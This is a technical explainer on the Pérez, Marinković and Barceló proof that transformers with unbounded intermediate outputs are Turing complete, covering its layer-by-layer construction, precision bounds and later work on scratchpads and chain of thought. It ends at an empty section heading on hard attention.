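# Scratchpads and Turing completeness in transformers: the 2019 theorem of Pérez, Marinković and Barceló and what later work made of it

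## Turing machines, transformers and intermediate tokens

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, can carry out any computation that a computer program can if it feeds its outputs back in as input and nothing limits the length of its sequence or the precision of its numbers. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved this in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* by constructing, for every Turing machine, a transformer that reproduces the machine's run with one output per step.

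The theorem shows that for each Turing machine there is a set of weights with which a transformer can simulate it. It does not show whether training would ever find those weights, and the proof relies on idealisations that no physical computer meets. Most of the later work examines how much of the result still holds when one of these idealisations is removed.

### Turing machines

Alan Turing described his machines in 1936 to define what it means to compute something by a fixed method. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that stands on one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. Its program is a transition function, a table that maps the current state and the symbol under the head to the symbol to write, the direction in which the head moves by one cell, and the next state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's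 *Turing Machines* defines the machine with an infinite tape and unlimited time, so that no function counts as uncomputable merely because memory or time ran out.

An example Turing machine has working states A, B and C, and a tape that is blank except for a single 1. It starts in state A with its head on the 1.

| Step | State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | x | right | B |
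| 2 | B | blank | blank | left | C |
| 3 | C | x | 1 | right | accept |

In step 3 the machine reads the x that it wrote in step 1. Any simulation has to handle such reads, where a cell's content depends on what the machine wrote on its last visit there, which may have been many steps earlier. If the input had been 11, the machine would have read a 1 in state B, for which the table entry is "halt and reject".

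The running time t(n) of a machine is the most steps it takes on any input of length n, and its space s(n) is the most tape cells it uses. The run above takes three steps and uses two cells. Such counts are also relevant to ordinary programs, because a Turing machine seems able to simulate every physically realisable computer, except possibly a quantum computer, with very little loss of efficiency (Arora and Barak, *Complexity Theory*, 2007).

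Changing one entry of the table makes the machine move right forever on 11 instead of rejecting. It still accepts only the input 1, but it never gives an answer on 11. The original machine *decides* its language (the set of strings it accepts) because it halts on every input with a yes or a no, while the altered machine only *recognises* the language. Course slides from the University of Washington count running forever as a way of rejecting. This works as a definition, but an observer can never be sure, just by watching, that the machine won't halt later.

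A class of systems is *Turing complete* if it contains, for every Turing machine, a member that computes the same thing on inputs of every length. A big enough lookup table can handle all inputs of up to a thousand symbols, but not inputs of every length. Pérez and colleagues define the term through acceptance. Their networks must accept exactly the languages that Turing machines recognise, and a network accepts a string if, after some finite number of outputs, it produces a vector from a fixed accepting set. A network can therefore reject a string simply by never producing such a vector. It is hard to ask for more computing power than Turing completeness provides, because most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis that for every computable problem there is a Turing machine that computes it.

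### What a transformer computes

A transformer works on tokens, which are symbols from a finite vocabulary. In a language model they are words or pieces of words, and in a proof they are often single letters. The model first replaces each token with a vector, or list of numbers, called an *embedding*. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) divides each layer into attention, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which computes on each position separately. Each part adds its result to the existing vector. After the last layer, an output function turns the final vector into a prediction of the next token.

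For attention, the layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query specifies what to look up, the key is the label under which a position can turn up, and the value is the content to fetch. The score of a position is the dot product of the query with that position's key: multiply the entries pairwise and add. (Practical models also divide the scores by the square root of the key's length, which the example below leaves out.)

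Let the query be (1, 2). For a position with key (1, 1) the score is 1·1 + 2·1 = 3.

| Position | Key | Value | Score | Softmax weight | Hard weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 1 |

The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. *Softmax attention*, which ordinary transformers use, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so every position gets a positive weight. Its output here is 0.67. *Hard attention* puts all the weight on the position with the highest score, so it returns exactly 1. If the values are symbols on a tape, hard attention reads a single cell, whereas softmax attention returns a mixture of three. Multiplying every score by ten would raise the top softmax weight to 0.99995, but no finite factor would raise it to 1.

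Hard attention needs a rule for ties. If position 2 also had the key (1, 1), hard attention as defined in the 2019 proof would split its weight equally and return 0.5. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, call this average-hard attention and note that others call it saturated attention. Some papers instead give all the weight to the leftmost tied position.

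This calculation does not depend on order. Swapping positions 1 and 3, along with their keys and values, leaves the output unchanged. Pérez and colleagues show that, without information about order, their transformer produces the same outputs for aabb as for aaabbb, because the outputs depend only on the proportions of the letters. It therefore cannot check whether the number of a's is even. To represent order, the model adds to each embedding a *positional encoding*, a vector that depends only on the position. The original transformer of 2017 used sines and cosines of the position. Theorists have also used the position i itself, or fractions such as 1/i.

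*Causal masking* lets each position attend only to itself and the positions before it. The model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. If the query in the table came from position 2, position 3 would have zero weight and the other two weights would be 0.27 and 0.73.

### Generating one token at a time

The transformer in the 2019 proof has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the whole input without a mask and produces keys and values. The decoder then produces the outputs, and its layers attend both to the earlier outputs, under a causal mask, and to the encoder's keys and values. GPT and similar language models are *decoder-only* transformers. They have no encoder, and the input is the beginning of the sequence that the model extends.

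Both designs are *autoregressive*, meaning that each output becomes part of the input for the next one. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write this as a recursion. Let f be the function that maps a sequence to its next token, and let a dot stand for joining a token to the end of a sequence. Then

f⁰(x) = x  and  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)).

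If f gives c after ab, and d after abc, then two steps from the input ab yield abcd. A model's *intermediate tokens* are the tokens it generates between the input and the answer and can read back. Chatbots usually draw each token at random from a probability distribution, whereas most proofs take the most probable token, so the same input always leads to the same run. The 2019 definition differs from the recursion by feeding back vectors instead of tokens. In the proof, though, each of these vectors records a machine state and a tape symbol, so it can serve as a token.

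Generation matters because a single pass has a fixed number of layers, regardless of the input's length or the problem's difficulty. Each step of a Turing machine depends on the result of the previous step, and there is no obvious way to fit a thousand such steps into the three layers of the 2019 proof's decoder. Each generated token allows another pass that can use the outputs of earlier passes, so generating a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes through the same three layers. Recurrent neural networks, an older design, make later steps depend on earlier ones by carrying a hidden state from each symbol to the next, and Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag had proved them Turing complete in the 1990s. Transformers have no such state, so they needed a separate proof. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest thinking of each intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state".

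Two quantities limit this process in practice. The first is the *context window*, the stretch of tokens the model can attend to when it produces the next one. A window of 1,024 tokens was normal in experiments in 2021. GPT-4 Turbo had 128,000, and Yang and colleagues put sequence lengths in the millions by 2025. All of these lengths are finite, but a simulation of arbitrary Turing machines has to allow for runs of any length.

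*Precision* is the number of bits used to store each number inside the network. Hardware fixes it in advance, while the 2019 proof places no bound on it. Many later proofs assume *log precision*, which lies between these two cases and grows with the logarithm of the total number of input and generated tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal say this is just enough to represent positions and sums across positions. For a million tokens, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so log precision means some constant multiple of 20 bits.

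### The words "scratchpad" and "chain of thought"

Pérez and colleagues credit the 2019 result to the network's ability to compute and access "internal dense representations of the data", and they stress that it needs no external memory. Their proof uses one output for each machine step, but they do not describe these outputs as a workspace or mention scratchpads or chains of thought.

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "scratchpad" for any sequence of intermediate tokens that a transformer produces before its final answer. To teach a model to add 29 and 57, they trained it on text that adds the digits column by column, writes down each carry, and only then states 86. They wanted to get around the fixed number of layers, which prevents a model that answers in one pass from doing more computation on a harder problem. Complexity theorists already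 used the word informally for the working tape of a Turing machine, so it also suits the 2019 theorem.

The term "chain of thought" followed in January 2022. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used it for a series of intermediate reasoning steps in natural language. They obtained these steps by putting a few worked examples into the prompt, with no further training. They granted that such a text could be called a solution, but preferred a name that suggests thinking step by step towards an answer, since solutions and explanations typically come after the answer. The practice is older than either name. Wei and colleagues cite work from 2017 that trained models to write out their steps in ordinary language.

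In one check, they had models print only dots before answering, as many as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. The models did about as well as with no intermediate tokens, so extra tokens by themselves did not help, at least for those models and with prompting alone. Simulating a Turing machine likewise depends on what the tokens record, because later passes have to read the machine's state and symbols from them.

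Some writers distinguish scratchpads from chains of thought. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the scratchpad as a workspace that stores results for later steps to reuse, and the chain of thought as a plain sequence in which nothing manages the intermediate values. Theorists tend to treat them as the same. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), for example, describes chain of thought as generating "scratchpad" tokens. The distinction does not affect the theorems, and either term can refer to the whole sequence of intermediate tokens.

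After the terms "scratchpad" and "chain of thought" came into use, theorists read the 2019 proof as a theorem about these techniques. Merrill and Sabharwal, who study how a transformer's power depends on the number of intermediate tokens, cite the construction as one of the precursors of their own. Strobl and colleagues class it with models that take intermediate steps before a decision, which they equate with the scratchpads and chains of thought used in practice. A chapter of lecture notes from November 2024, *Transformers with intermediate steps*, restates the result for a decoder without an encoder, using a proof that combines the original with several later ones. In this version, for every Turing machine there is a decoder with average-hard attention that, after some number of intermediate steps, outputs an "accept" token if the machine accepts and a "reject" token if it halts and rejects.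 If the machine runs forever, the decoder never outputs either token.

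## The 2019 proof, step by step

Pérez and colleagues state in Theorem 3.4 that the class of transformer networks with positional encodings is Turing complete. They construct, without training, a transformer that simulates a given Turing machine. They take some of the weights directly from the machine's transition table, and the rest depend only on how many states and symbols the machine has.

*Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021), the journal version of the proof, gives the network's size in the theorem. One encoder layer and three decoder layers are enough for any Turing machine, and the positional encoding of position i consists of a constant and the numbers i, 1/i and 1/i². The only size that depends on the machine is the length of the vectors, which is 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11 for a machine with |Q| states and |Σ| tape symbols. The number of weights is therefore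 the same for inputs of any length.

Pérez and colleagues require that a Turing machine be able, in linear time, to compute the embedding and the positional encoding and to check membership in the accepting set. The 2021 version allows polynomial time. Without a computability requirement, a positional encoding could have a 1 at position i exactly when the i-th Turing machine halts, which would give the transformer access to something that no Turing machine can compute.

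### The machine and an example run

The proof deals with Turing machines of one standard form, and every Turing machine has an equivalent of this form. The tape starts at cell 0 and extends infinitely to the right. An input of n symbols occupies cells 1 to n, and all other cells are blank. The head starts on cell 0 and moves one cell left or right at every step, never going left of cell 0. The machine first crosses the whole input in a special reading state, writing each symbol back unchanged, and begins its main computation when it reaches the blank after the input.

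One example is a machine that accepts the strings of a's and b's that end in b. It has five states (init, read, back, turn and accept) and four tape symbols (a, b, x and the blank), so the vectors have 10 + 16 + 11 = 37 entries. After reading the input, the machine steps back onto the last symbol. If it finds a b there, it replaces the b with an x, moves one cell right, moves back and accepts. Otherwise, it moves right forever. The task doesn't require the x or the last two moves, but the example includes them so that the head returns to a cell whose content has changed.

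On the input ab, the run looks like this:

| Step | Cell | State | Reads | Writes | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | init | blank | blank | right |
| 1 | 1 | read | a | a | right |
| 2 | 2 | read | b | b | right |
| 3 | 3 | read | blank | blank | left |
| 4 | 2 | back | b | x | right |
| 5 | 3 | turn | blank | blank | left |
| 6 | 2 | accept | x | – | – |

The proof has a symbol for each column. At step i, the machine is in state q(i) with its head on cell c(i). It reads s(i), writes v(i) and moves the head by m(i), which is +1 for right and −1 for left.

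### What the outputs record

The decoder produces one vector per machine step. Output i holds the state q(i), the symbol s(i) under the head, and the last move m(i−1). In the example, output 4 is (back, b, left) and output 5 is (turn, blank, right). The decoder starts from a fixed vector, output 0, which holds the initial state, a blank, and a 0 for the last move because none has happened yet.

No single output stores the whole tape, but the outputs together determine the content of every cell. For example, cell 2 contains an x at step 5, although output 5 has no entry for cell 2. The earlier moves show that the head was on cell 2 at step 4, and output 4 shows that the machine wrote an x there, because the transition table maps the state *back* and the symbol b to a write of x. At each step, the network uses the outputs to compute only the content of the cell the head is about to read.

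States and symbols appear as *one-hot* vectors, which have a 1 in the item's place and a 0 everywhere else. If the order of the symbols is a, b, x, blank, then b is (0, 1, 0, 0). With five states, four symbols and two directions, there are at most 40 different outputs besides the starting vector. The 2021 version makes a finite set of outputs a general requirement, so the decoder's final function must map every vector to the embedding of a letter from some finite alphabet.

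The proof is by induction. If outputs 0 to i are correct, one pass of the decoder must use them to produce a correct output i + 1, which consists of the next state, the move just made, and the symbol under the head after that move. During this pass, every position carries a working vector with space for intermediate results.

| Part of the vector | Entries in the example | Where the content comes from |
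|---|---|---|
| Current state, symbol under the head, last move | 10 | The output at this position |
| Next state, symbol written, this move, last move, two head positions | 13 | First and second decoder layers |
| An input symbol and its index; the symbol written at the last visit and the step of that visit | 10 | The encoder and the third decoder layer |
| 1, i + 1, 1/(i + 1), 1/(i + 1)² | 4 | The positional encoding |

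The last row contains i + 1 instead of i because output 0 stands at position 1.

Each layer adds its result to the existing vector through the residual connections, and the proof depends on this. A layer writes new results into entries that were zero and leaves the others as they are. To erase an entry, it adds that entry's negative. Pérez and colleagues leave open whether a transformer without residual connections could be Turing complete.

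### Copying the input

Pérez and colleagues score a position by minus the absolute value of the dot product, instead of the dot product. Hard attention then selects the position whose dot product is nearest to zero. This is convenient for finding matches, because the difference between two numbers is zero exactly when they are equal. A small feed-forward network can compute −|x| as −relu(x) − relu(−x), where relu(x) is x for positive x and 0 otherwise.

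For each input position k, the encoder produces only a key (k, −1) and a value containing the k-th symbol and the number k. In the first decoder layer, position i has the query (1, i + 1), so its dot product with the key is k − (i + 1). This is zero when k = i + 1, and attention copies the input symbol that the machine will read at step i + 1.

Once i + 1 is greater than n, no key matches exactly. The nearest index is then n, so attention keeps returning the last input symbol. For i = 3 in the example, the dot products are 1 − 4 = −3 and 2 − 4 = −2, so attention selects the second symbol and returns b together with the index 2. The simulation uses only the index, because comparing 2 with i + 1 = 4 shows that the machine has already passed the end of the input.

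### First decoder layer: the transition function

The first decoder layer's self-attention changes nothing. The layer then copies the input symbol, and its feed-forward network applies the machine's transition function to the state and symbol at each position.

The network has one unit for every pair of a state and a symbol, 20 in the example. The unit for the pair (back, b) adds the vector's entry for "back" to its entry for "b" and subtracts 1. The result is 1 if both entries are 1, and 0 or −1 otherwise. The network then clamps every unit to the range from 0 to 1, so −1 becomes 0. Only the unit for the current pair is now 1, and all the others are 0.

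The network then multiplies the units' values by a matrix. The matrix's row for (back, b) contains the table entry for that pair: next state turn, written symbol x, move +1. Since only the unit for (back, b) is at 1 and the others are at 0, the multiplication picks out this row. The clamping is the only nonlinear operation, so a two-layer feed-forward network can compute the whole transition function. A machine with a bigger table needs a wider network of the same depth.

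All positions do this in parallel, each recomputing the transition of its own step. This restores the moves m(0), ..., m(i) and the written symbols v(0), ..., v(i) to the working vectors, even though the outputs don't record the written symbols. The last position now has the next state and the move for output i + 1. It still needs the symbol under the head, which the other two layers find.

### Second decoder layer: the position of the head

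In their lecture slides, Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers and Turing Machines*, ask how a transformer, which has no memory, can simulate the head of a Turing machine. Their answer is to sum all the previous moves. Since the head starts on cell 0,

c(i+1) = m(0) + m(1) + ... + m(i).

Attention computes averages rather than sums because its weights always add up to 1. The second decoder layer sets all queries and keys to zero, so every position gets the same score and hard attention divides its weight equally among the i + 1 positions. The result is the average move, c(i+1)/(i+1), where c(i+1) is the cell the head is about to stand on. For i = 3, the moves are +1, +1, +1 and −1, which take the head to cell 2, and their average is 2/4 = 0.5.

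This step depends on how hard attention handles ties. If it gave all the weight to the leftmost tied position, this layer would return only the first move.

The layer also averages the last moves m(j−1) over the same positions to get c(i)/(i+1), which is 3/4 for i = 3. Each output includes the last move so that the layer can compute this average. In the next layer, the search from position i uses c(i+1), the cell the head is moving to, while later searches can find position i by c(i), the cell the head was on when the machine wrote.

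### Third decoder layer: the last visit to a cell

The symbol the head will read on cell c(i+1) is the one the machine wrote there on its last visit. Pérez and colleagues write ℓ(i+1) for the step of that visit, which is the largest j ≤ i with c(j) = c(i+1). The third decoder layer has to attend to exactly this position.

It cannot simply compare the fractions from the second layer, because they have different denominators. At position 3, the target cell 2 appears as 2/4, while position 2 has the same cell as 2/3. The solution resembles cross-multiplication. The query at position i and the key at position j are

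query: ( c(i+1)/(i+1), 1/(i+1), 1/(3(i+1)²) )

key: ( 1/(j+1), −c(j)/(j+1), 1/(j+1)² ).

All these entries are numbers that the position already has, up to a constant factor. The values 1/i and 1/i² are in the positional encoding for this purpose. With the abbreviation eₖ = 1/(k+1), the dot product is

eᵢeⱼ · ( c(i+1) − c(j) + eᵢeⱼ/3 ).

This product is the *raw score* of step j, and attention selects the step whose raw score is nearest to zero. The first two terms in the bracket compare the cells. The third is a small correction that decides between visits to the same cell.

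Suppose first that the head was on the target cell at step j. The cell terms cancel, and the raw score is (eᵢeⱼ)²/3. Since eⱼ is at most 1, this score is at most eᵢ²/3.

If the head was on some other cell at step j, the cell numbers differ by at least 1. The correction is at most 1/3, so the absolute value of the bracket is at least 2/3. Since step j is no later than step i, eⱼ ≥ eᵢ, and the raw score is at least 2eᵢ²/3 away from zero. Every visit to the target cell therefore has a raw score closer to zero than any visit to another cell.

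If the machine has visited the target cell several times, the raw score (eᵢeⱼ)²/3 gets smaller as j grows, so hard attention selects the latest visit. Without the correction, all these visits would score zero, and hard attention would return a mixture of everything the machine had written there. Any positive factor below 1/2 could replace 1/3, and the two ranges would stay apart by the same argument.

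The last case is a cell that the head has never visited. Because the machine never moves left of cell 0, such a cell lies to the right of every visited cell, and the difference c(i+1) − c(j) is at least 1 for every j. The head has just moved from the neighbouring cell, so the difference is exactly 1 for the latest step, j = i. The factor eᵢeⱼ is also smallest at j = i, so attention selects step i.

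If the head reaches a cell at step i+1 that it has not visited before, Pérez and colleagues define ℓ(i+1) as i. The head moves at every step, so it cannot have been on that cell at step i. The value i therefore marks the cell as new and cannot be confused with a real earlier visit.

For the run on ab, the raw scores from i = 2 onwards are as follows.

| i | Target cell | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Selected step |
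|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.037 | 0.343 | 0.115 | | | | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.521 | 0.130 | 0.0023 | −0.061 | | | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.613 | 0.203 | 0.068 | 0.0008 | 0.041 | | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.343 | 0.086 | 0.0010 | −0.041 | 0.0004 | −0.028 | 4 |

At i = 3, the head is about to return from cell 3 to cell 2. The raw score of step 2 is

1/4 · 1/3 · (2 − 2 + 1/36) = 1/432 ≈ 0.0023,

and the score of step 3 is 1/4 · 1/4 · (2 − 3 + 1/48) ≈ −0.061. The negative number is smaller but further from zero, so attention selects step 2. With the dot product alone as the score, it would have selected step 0. The bounds from the proof also hold: eᵢ² is 1/16, so visits to cell 2 must score at most 0.021 and all others must be at least 0.042 away from zero.

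At i = 2, the head is about to enter cell 3 for the first time. The raw scores fall steadily towards the latest step, so attention selects step 2. Since this is i itself, the cell is new.

Before i = 5, the machine visited cell 2 twice, writing b at step 2 and x at step 4. The raw scores for these steps are about 0.0010 and 0.0004, so attention selects step 4 and retrieves x. The gap between the scores is below 0.001 after only six steps, and such gaps shrink as runs get longer, so the numbers need more and more bits.

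Attention copies the written symbol v(j) and the step number j from the selected position, which can be any number of steps back. If the Turing machine's head left cell 2 and returned a thousand steps later, the layer would have to attend to an output from a thousand steps earlier. Each lookup scores every earlier step, so a run of a thousand steps takes about half a million comparisons in this layer, even if the decoder reuses its earlier results.

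### Choosing the next symbol

The last position now has three candidates for the symbol under the head: an input symbol from the encoder, a blank, and the symbol from the last visit. The decoder's final function, a feed-forward network, uses two numbers, each 0 or 1, to choose among them.

To get the first number, the network takes i + 1, subtracts the index that came from the encoder, and clamps the result to the range from 0 to 1. This number is 0 while the machine is still reading its input and 1 afterwards. To get the second, the network clamps ℓ(i+1) − (i − 1) to the same range. The result is 1 if the selected step was i, meaning the cell is new, and 0 otherwise.

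| Output | Past the input? | New cell? | Symbol | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | a | input |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | b | input |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | blank | new cell |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | b | write at step 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | blank | write at step 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | x | write at step 4 |

The choice works like an if-statement. To choose between two one-hot vectors y and z with a number b that is 0 or 1, the network subtracts b from every entry of y, adds b − 1 to every entry of z, clamps both results and adds them together. If b is 0, y is unchanged and every entry of z drops to zero or below, so clamping removes z. If b is 1, clamping removes y instead and leaves z unchanged. The network uses this construction twice, first to choose between a blank and the earlier write, and then to choose between the result and the input symbol.

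In output 4, the machine reads the input's b again, but the symbol comes from the write at step 2, not from the encoder. This always works because the machine starts by walking across the input and writing every symbol back to its cell. After that, the simulation no longer uses the encoder's symbols. The blank in output 5 also comes from an earlier write, because the head had already visited cell 3.

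The final function then puts the next state, the chosen symbol and the last move in their assigned positions and sets all other entries to zero. This completes output i + 1, and the induction continues with one more vector in the history.

The accepting set contains every vector that has an accepting state in its state part. Output 6 is such a vector, so the network accepts ab after six outputs, one for each step of the machine. On the input ba, the machine moves right forever, so the network keeps producing outputs, none of which contains the accepting state. The network therefore accepts the same strings as the machine. Since the recipe works for any machine of the standard form, this proves the theorem.

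### Other constructions

*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calls the 2019 construction the fundamental work on the Turing completeness of transformers and notes that many later works borrow its techniques.

The lecture slides by Chiang and colleagues contain a version with a simpler score. It uses a decoder without an encoder, and its positional encoding consists of 1/(i+1), 1, i and i². An additional attention step first recovers the head's cell as a whole number h from the fraction h/(i+1). In this step, the score of position j is proportional to 2hj − j², which is largest at j = h. If h is 2, for example, the values of 2hj − j² for positions 0 to 3 are 0, 3, 4 and 3.

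The search for the last visit uses the same parabola. If the head is about to move to cell h, an earlier visit to cell g scores 2hg − g², plus a small bonus that grows with the step number. Before the bonus, visits to cell h score at least 1 more than visits to any other cell. The bonus never exceeds 1/2, so the latest visit to cell h scores highest. This score is an ordinary dot product and needs no absolute value.

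In the 2019 proof a token records the symbol read, whereas in the slides it records the next state, the symbol written and the move. If the head enters a new cell, the decoder looks up the symbol with that index in the prompt, so the initial walk across the input is unnecessary. Merrill and Sabharwal also use no encoder and produce one output per machine step, with a lookup based on layer normalisation.

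*Big Bird* (2020) adapts the 2019 strategy to transformers with sparse attention, in which each position attends to only some of the others. Such a transformer cannot search the whole history at once, so the proof spreads the search over several decoding steps, and one output no longer corresponds to one step of the machine. The search can be split this way because the maximum of a long list is the largest of the maxima of its parts.

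The 2019 paper also proves that another architecture, the Neural GPU, is Turing complete (Theorem 4.1). A Neural GPU repeatedly updates a grid of numbers with convolutions, so each cell's new value depends on the cells near it. Pérez and colleagues prove the theorem by showing that a Neural GPU can simulate a recurrent neural network, a design already known to be Turing complete.

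## What the 2019 theorem assumes about precision, length and attention

The 2019 proof assumes exact arithmetic and a decoder that can produce an unlimited number of outputs and always attend to them. It also relies on hard attention, an unusual attention score, a tailored positional encoding, residual connections and a definition of acceptance under which a run may never end. Of these assumptions, real hardware most plainly violates exact arithmetic. The 2019 paper proves that transformers without positional encodings are not Turing complete, and argues from this that transformers with fixed precision are not either.

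### How many bits a run needs

Pérez and colleagues let every weight and intermediate value be any rational number, so the network can store 1/3 or 1/1,000,000 without rounding. Each number takes finitely many bits, but the theorem sets no upper limit on how many. The number of bits a run needs depends mainly on the third decoder layer, which finds the last visit to a cell by comparing raw scores.

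At step i, a visit to the right cell has a raw score of at most (1/3)/(i+1)², while the score for any other cell is at least (2/3)/(i+1)² away from zero, so the gap is at least 1/(3(i+1)²). For i + 1 = 1,000, this bound is one three-millionth, which 22 bits after the binary point can resolve because 2²² is about 4.2 million.

It takes more bits to tell apart two visits to the same cell. The hardest case is a head that moves back and forth between two cells. Its last visit to the target cell was then at step i − 1 and the one before at step i − 3, and the raw scores of these visits differ by

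1/(3(i+1)²) · ( 1/(i−2)² − 1/i² ) ≈ 4/(3(i+1)⁵).

| Steps (i + 1) | Gap between right and wrong cell | Bits | Gap between two visits to one cell | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.3 · 10⁻⁷ | 22 | 1.3 · 10⁻¹⁵ | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3 · 10⁻¹³ | 42 | 1.3 · 10⁻³⁰ | 100 |

Resolving the finer gap takes about 5 · log₂(i+1) bits, so doubling the length of the run adds five bits. The number i takes another 10 or 20 bits before the binary point. Rounding in the steps leading to the score requires some further bits, but their number also grows no faster than the logarithm.

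Exact fractions also take few bits to write. For a visit to the right cell, the raw score is 1 divided by 3(i+1)²(j+1)², a denominator of at most 42 bits in a run of a thousand steps.

With 16 bits after the binary point, the search can fail within a dozen steps. Suppose that at i = 12 the head is about to return to a cell it visited at steps 9 and 11. The raw scores are 1/50,700 and 1/73,008, and both round to 1/65,536. Hard attention then splits its weight between the two visits and returns a mixture of the two symbols, even if the network computes the scores exactly before rounding them.

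A corollary in the 2021 version states that if a Turing machine decides a language within T(n) steps, then a transformer with at most log T(n) bits of precision and at most T(n) outputs recognises it. Taken literally, this allows ten bits for a thousand steps. Pérez and colleagues justify the figure by noting that ten bits are enough to number the positions, but the search for the last visit needs about five times as many. The corollary therefore holds up to a constant factor, which complexity theorists usually ignore. With that factor included, a machine that takes n³ steps needs about 150 bits for an input of 1,000 symbols, which means a billion steps.

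Logarithmic growth in precision is enough when the running time has a known bound. The theorem assumes unlimited precision because it also covers machines without such a bound, including those that run forever on some inputs. In this construction, no fixed number of bits is enough for a run that never ends.

### What fixed precision rules out

The argument about fixed precision starts from transformers without positional encodings. Pérez and colleagues call them *proportion invariant*: two inputs with the same proportions of letters lead to the same outputs. The reason is visible in the attention formula. Let v be a letter's value vector and w its weight before normalisation (in softmax, e to the power of the score). On the input aabb, attention returns

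(2·w(a)·v(a) + 2·w(b)·v(b)) / (2·w(a) + 2·w(b)).

For aaabbb, every 2 in the calculation becomes a 3, and the factor cancels. So after each encoder layer, every a has the same vector in both inputs, and so does every b. The decoder uses the input only through this kind of attention, so by induction its outputs are also the same for both inputs. The argument applies to softmax attention and to hard attention that splits its weight between ties.

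A network without positional encodings can still use the proportions of symbols in its input. The 2019 paper constructs one that accepts the strings with more a's than b's. The network represents a by 1 and b by −1, averages over the input, and accepts if the average is positive. For aab, the average is 1/3. No finite automaton can recognise this language, because it would have to count without limit.

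If the model has positional encodings but stores them with a fixed number of bits, only finitely many encodings exist, and positions must share them. Pérez and colleagues point out that a letter together with its positional encoding then behaves like a letter from a larger alphabet, so with four encodings, a and b become eight letters. They conclude from proportion invariance that a transformer with fixed precision is not Turing complete.

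The paper leaves the last step to the reader, and the pair aabb and aaabbb does not always complete the argument. If one code marks the first position and another marks all the rest, the proportions differ, because the letter with the first code makes up 1/4 of aabb and 1/6 of aaabbb.

A transformer of this kind cannot distinguish some strings of equal length. With k position codes, two of the first k + 1 positions, p and a later position q, must share a code. Take the string with a's through position p and b's from p + 1 to k + 1, and swap the letters at p and q to get a second string. The encoder receives the same vectors in a different order, so the network produces the same outputs for both strings. But only the first string has all its a's before its b's, so the transformer cannot check this property, which a Turing machine can check in one pass over the input.

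This argument depends on an encoder in which every position attends to the whole input. Decoder-only models have a causal mask, which provides some information about order even without positional encoding. For example, one masked layer can compute the share of a's so far at each position, and a second can average these shares, giving a result that depends on where the a's occur.

| Input | Shares of a's so far | Average at the last position |
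|---|---|---|
| aabb | 1, 1, 2/3, 1/2 | 0.792 |
| aaabbb | 1, 1, 1, 3/4, 3/5, 1/2 | 0.808 |

The two inputs now lead to different results, so proportion invariance fails for masked models, and so does the proof that fixed precision is too weak, which relies on it. Even for the 2019 architecture, the argument limits only the information the decoder can get from the input. It does not limit how the decoder uses its own earlier outputs, because the decoder attends to those under a causal mask.

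*Big Bird* gives a different reason for calling arbitrary precision necessary: without it, transformers would be "bounded finite state machines". That would follow if a model's only memory were a fixed number of bits, but the sequence of outputs is also memory, and it grows with every step. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves the claim in its title for decoder-only models whose positional encoding depends only on the distance between two tokens.

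### Unlimited outputs and runs that never end

The construction produces one output per machine step, so a run of a million steps takes a million outputs. No limit on the number of outputs set in advance would work for all machines, because no algorithm can determine for every machine and input whether or when the machine halts.

The decoder must also attend to all of these outputs, because its second layer finds the head by averaging every move since step 0. In the example run on ab, the moves up to i = 5 are right, right, right, left, right and left. Their average is 2/6, which corresponds to cell 2. If the decoder could attend only to the last three outputs, it would average left, right and left to get −1/3. The simulation could not recover the head's position, and the third layer could not retrieve any symbol written before step 3. Because of this dependence, researchers disagree about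 whether "Turing complete" is the right term for real models, and *Position* (2026) argues that the property relies heavily on context management.

The theorem also assumes, less obviously, that a transformer can produce outputs that are not part of its answer. Roberts (2023), in *On the Computational Power of Decoder-Only Transformer Language Models*, compares the output sequence to the tape of a machine that can write new symbols but never erase old ones. Hao Wang showed in 1957 that such machines can still compute everything a Turing machine can, provided that they have spare squares for intermediate results. A transformer needs its extra outputs for the same purpose. Roberts suspects that a model without them would be much weaker, but does not prove it.

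The definition of acceptance allows these unlimited runs. A network in the 2019 proof may produce any number of outputs before accepting and never has to signal a rejection, whereas many sequence models stop when they produce an end-of-sequence token.

Some languages that Turing machines recognise have no machine that halts on every input. If the definition required a "no" for every rejected string, no computable network could recognise those languages. For machines that always halt, the construction already provides both answers, because every output contains the machine's state, which shows whether the machine has accepted or rejected. The 2021 corollary on running time uses machines with both accepting and rejecting states.

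### Hard attention and the absolute value

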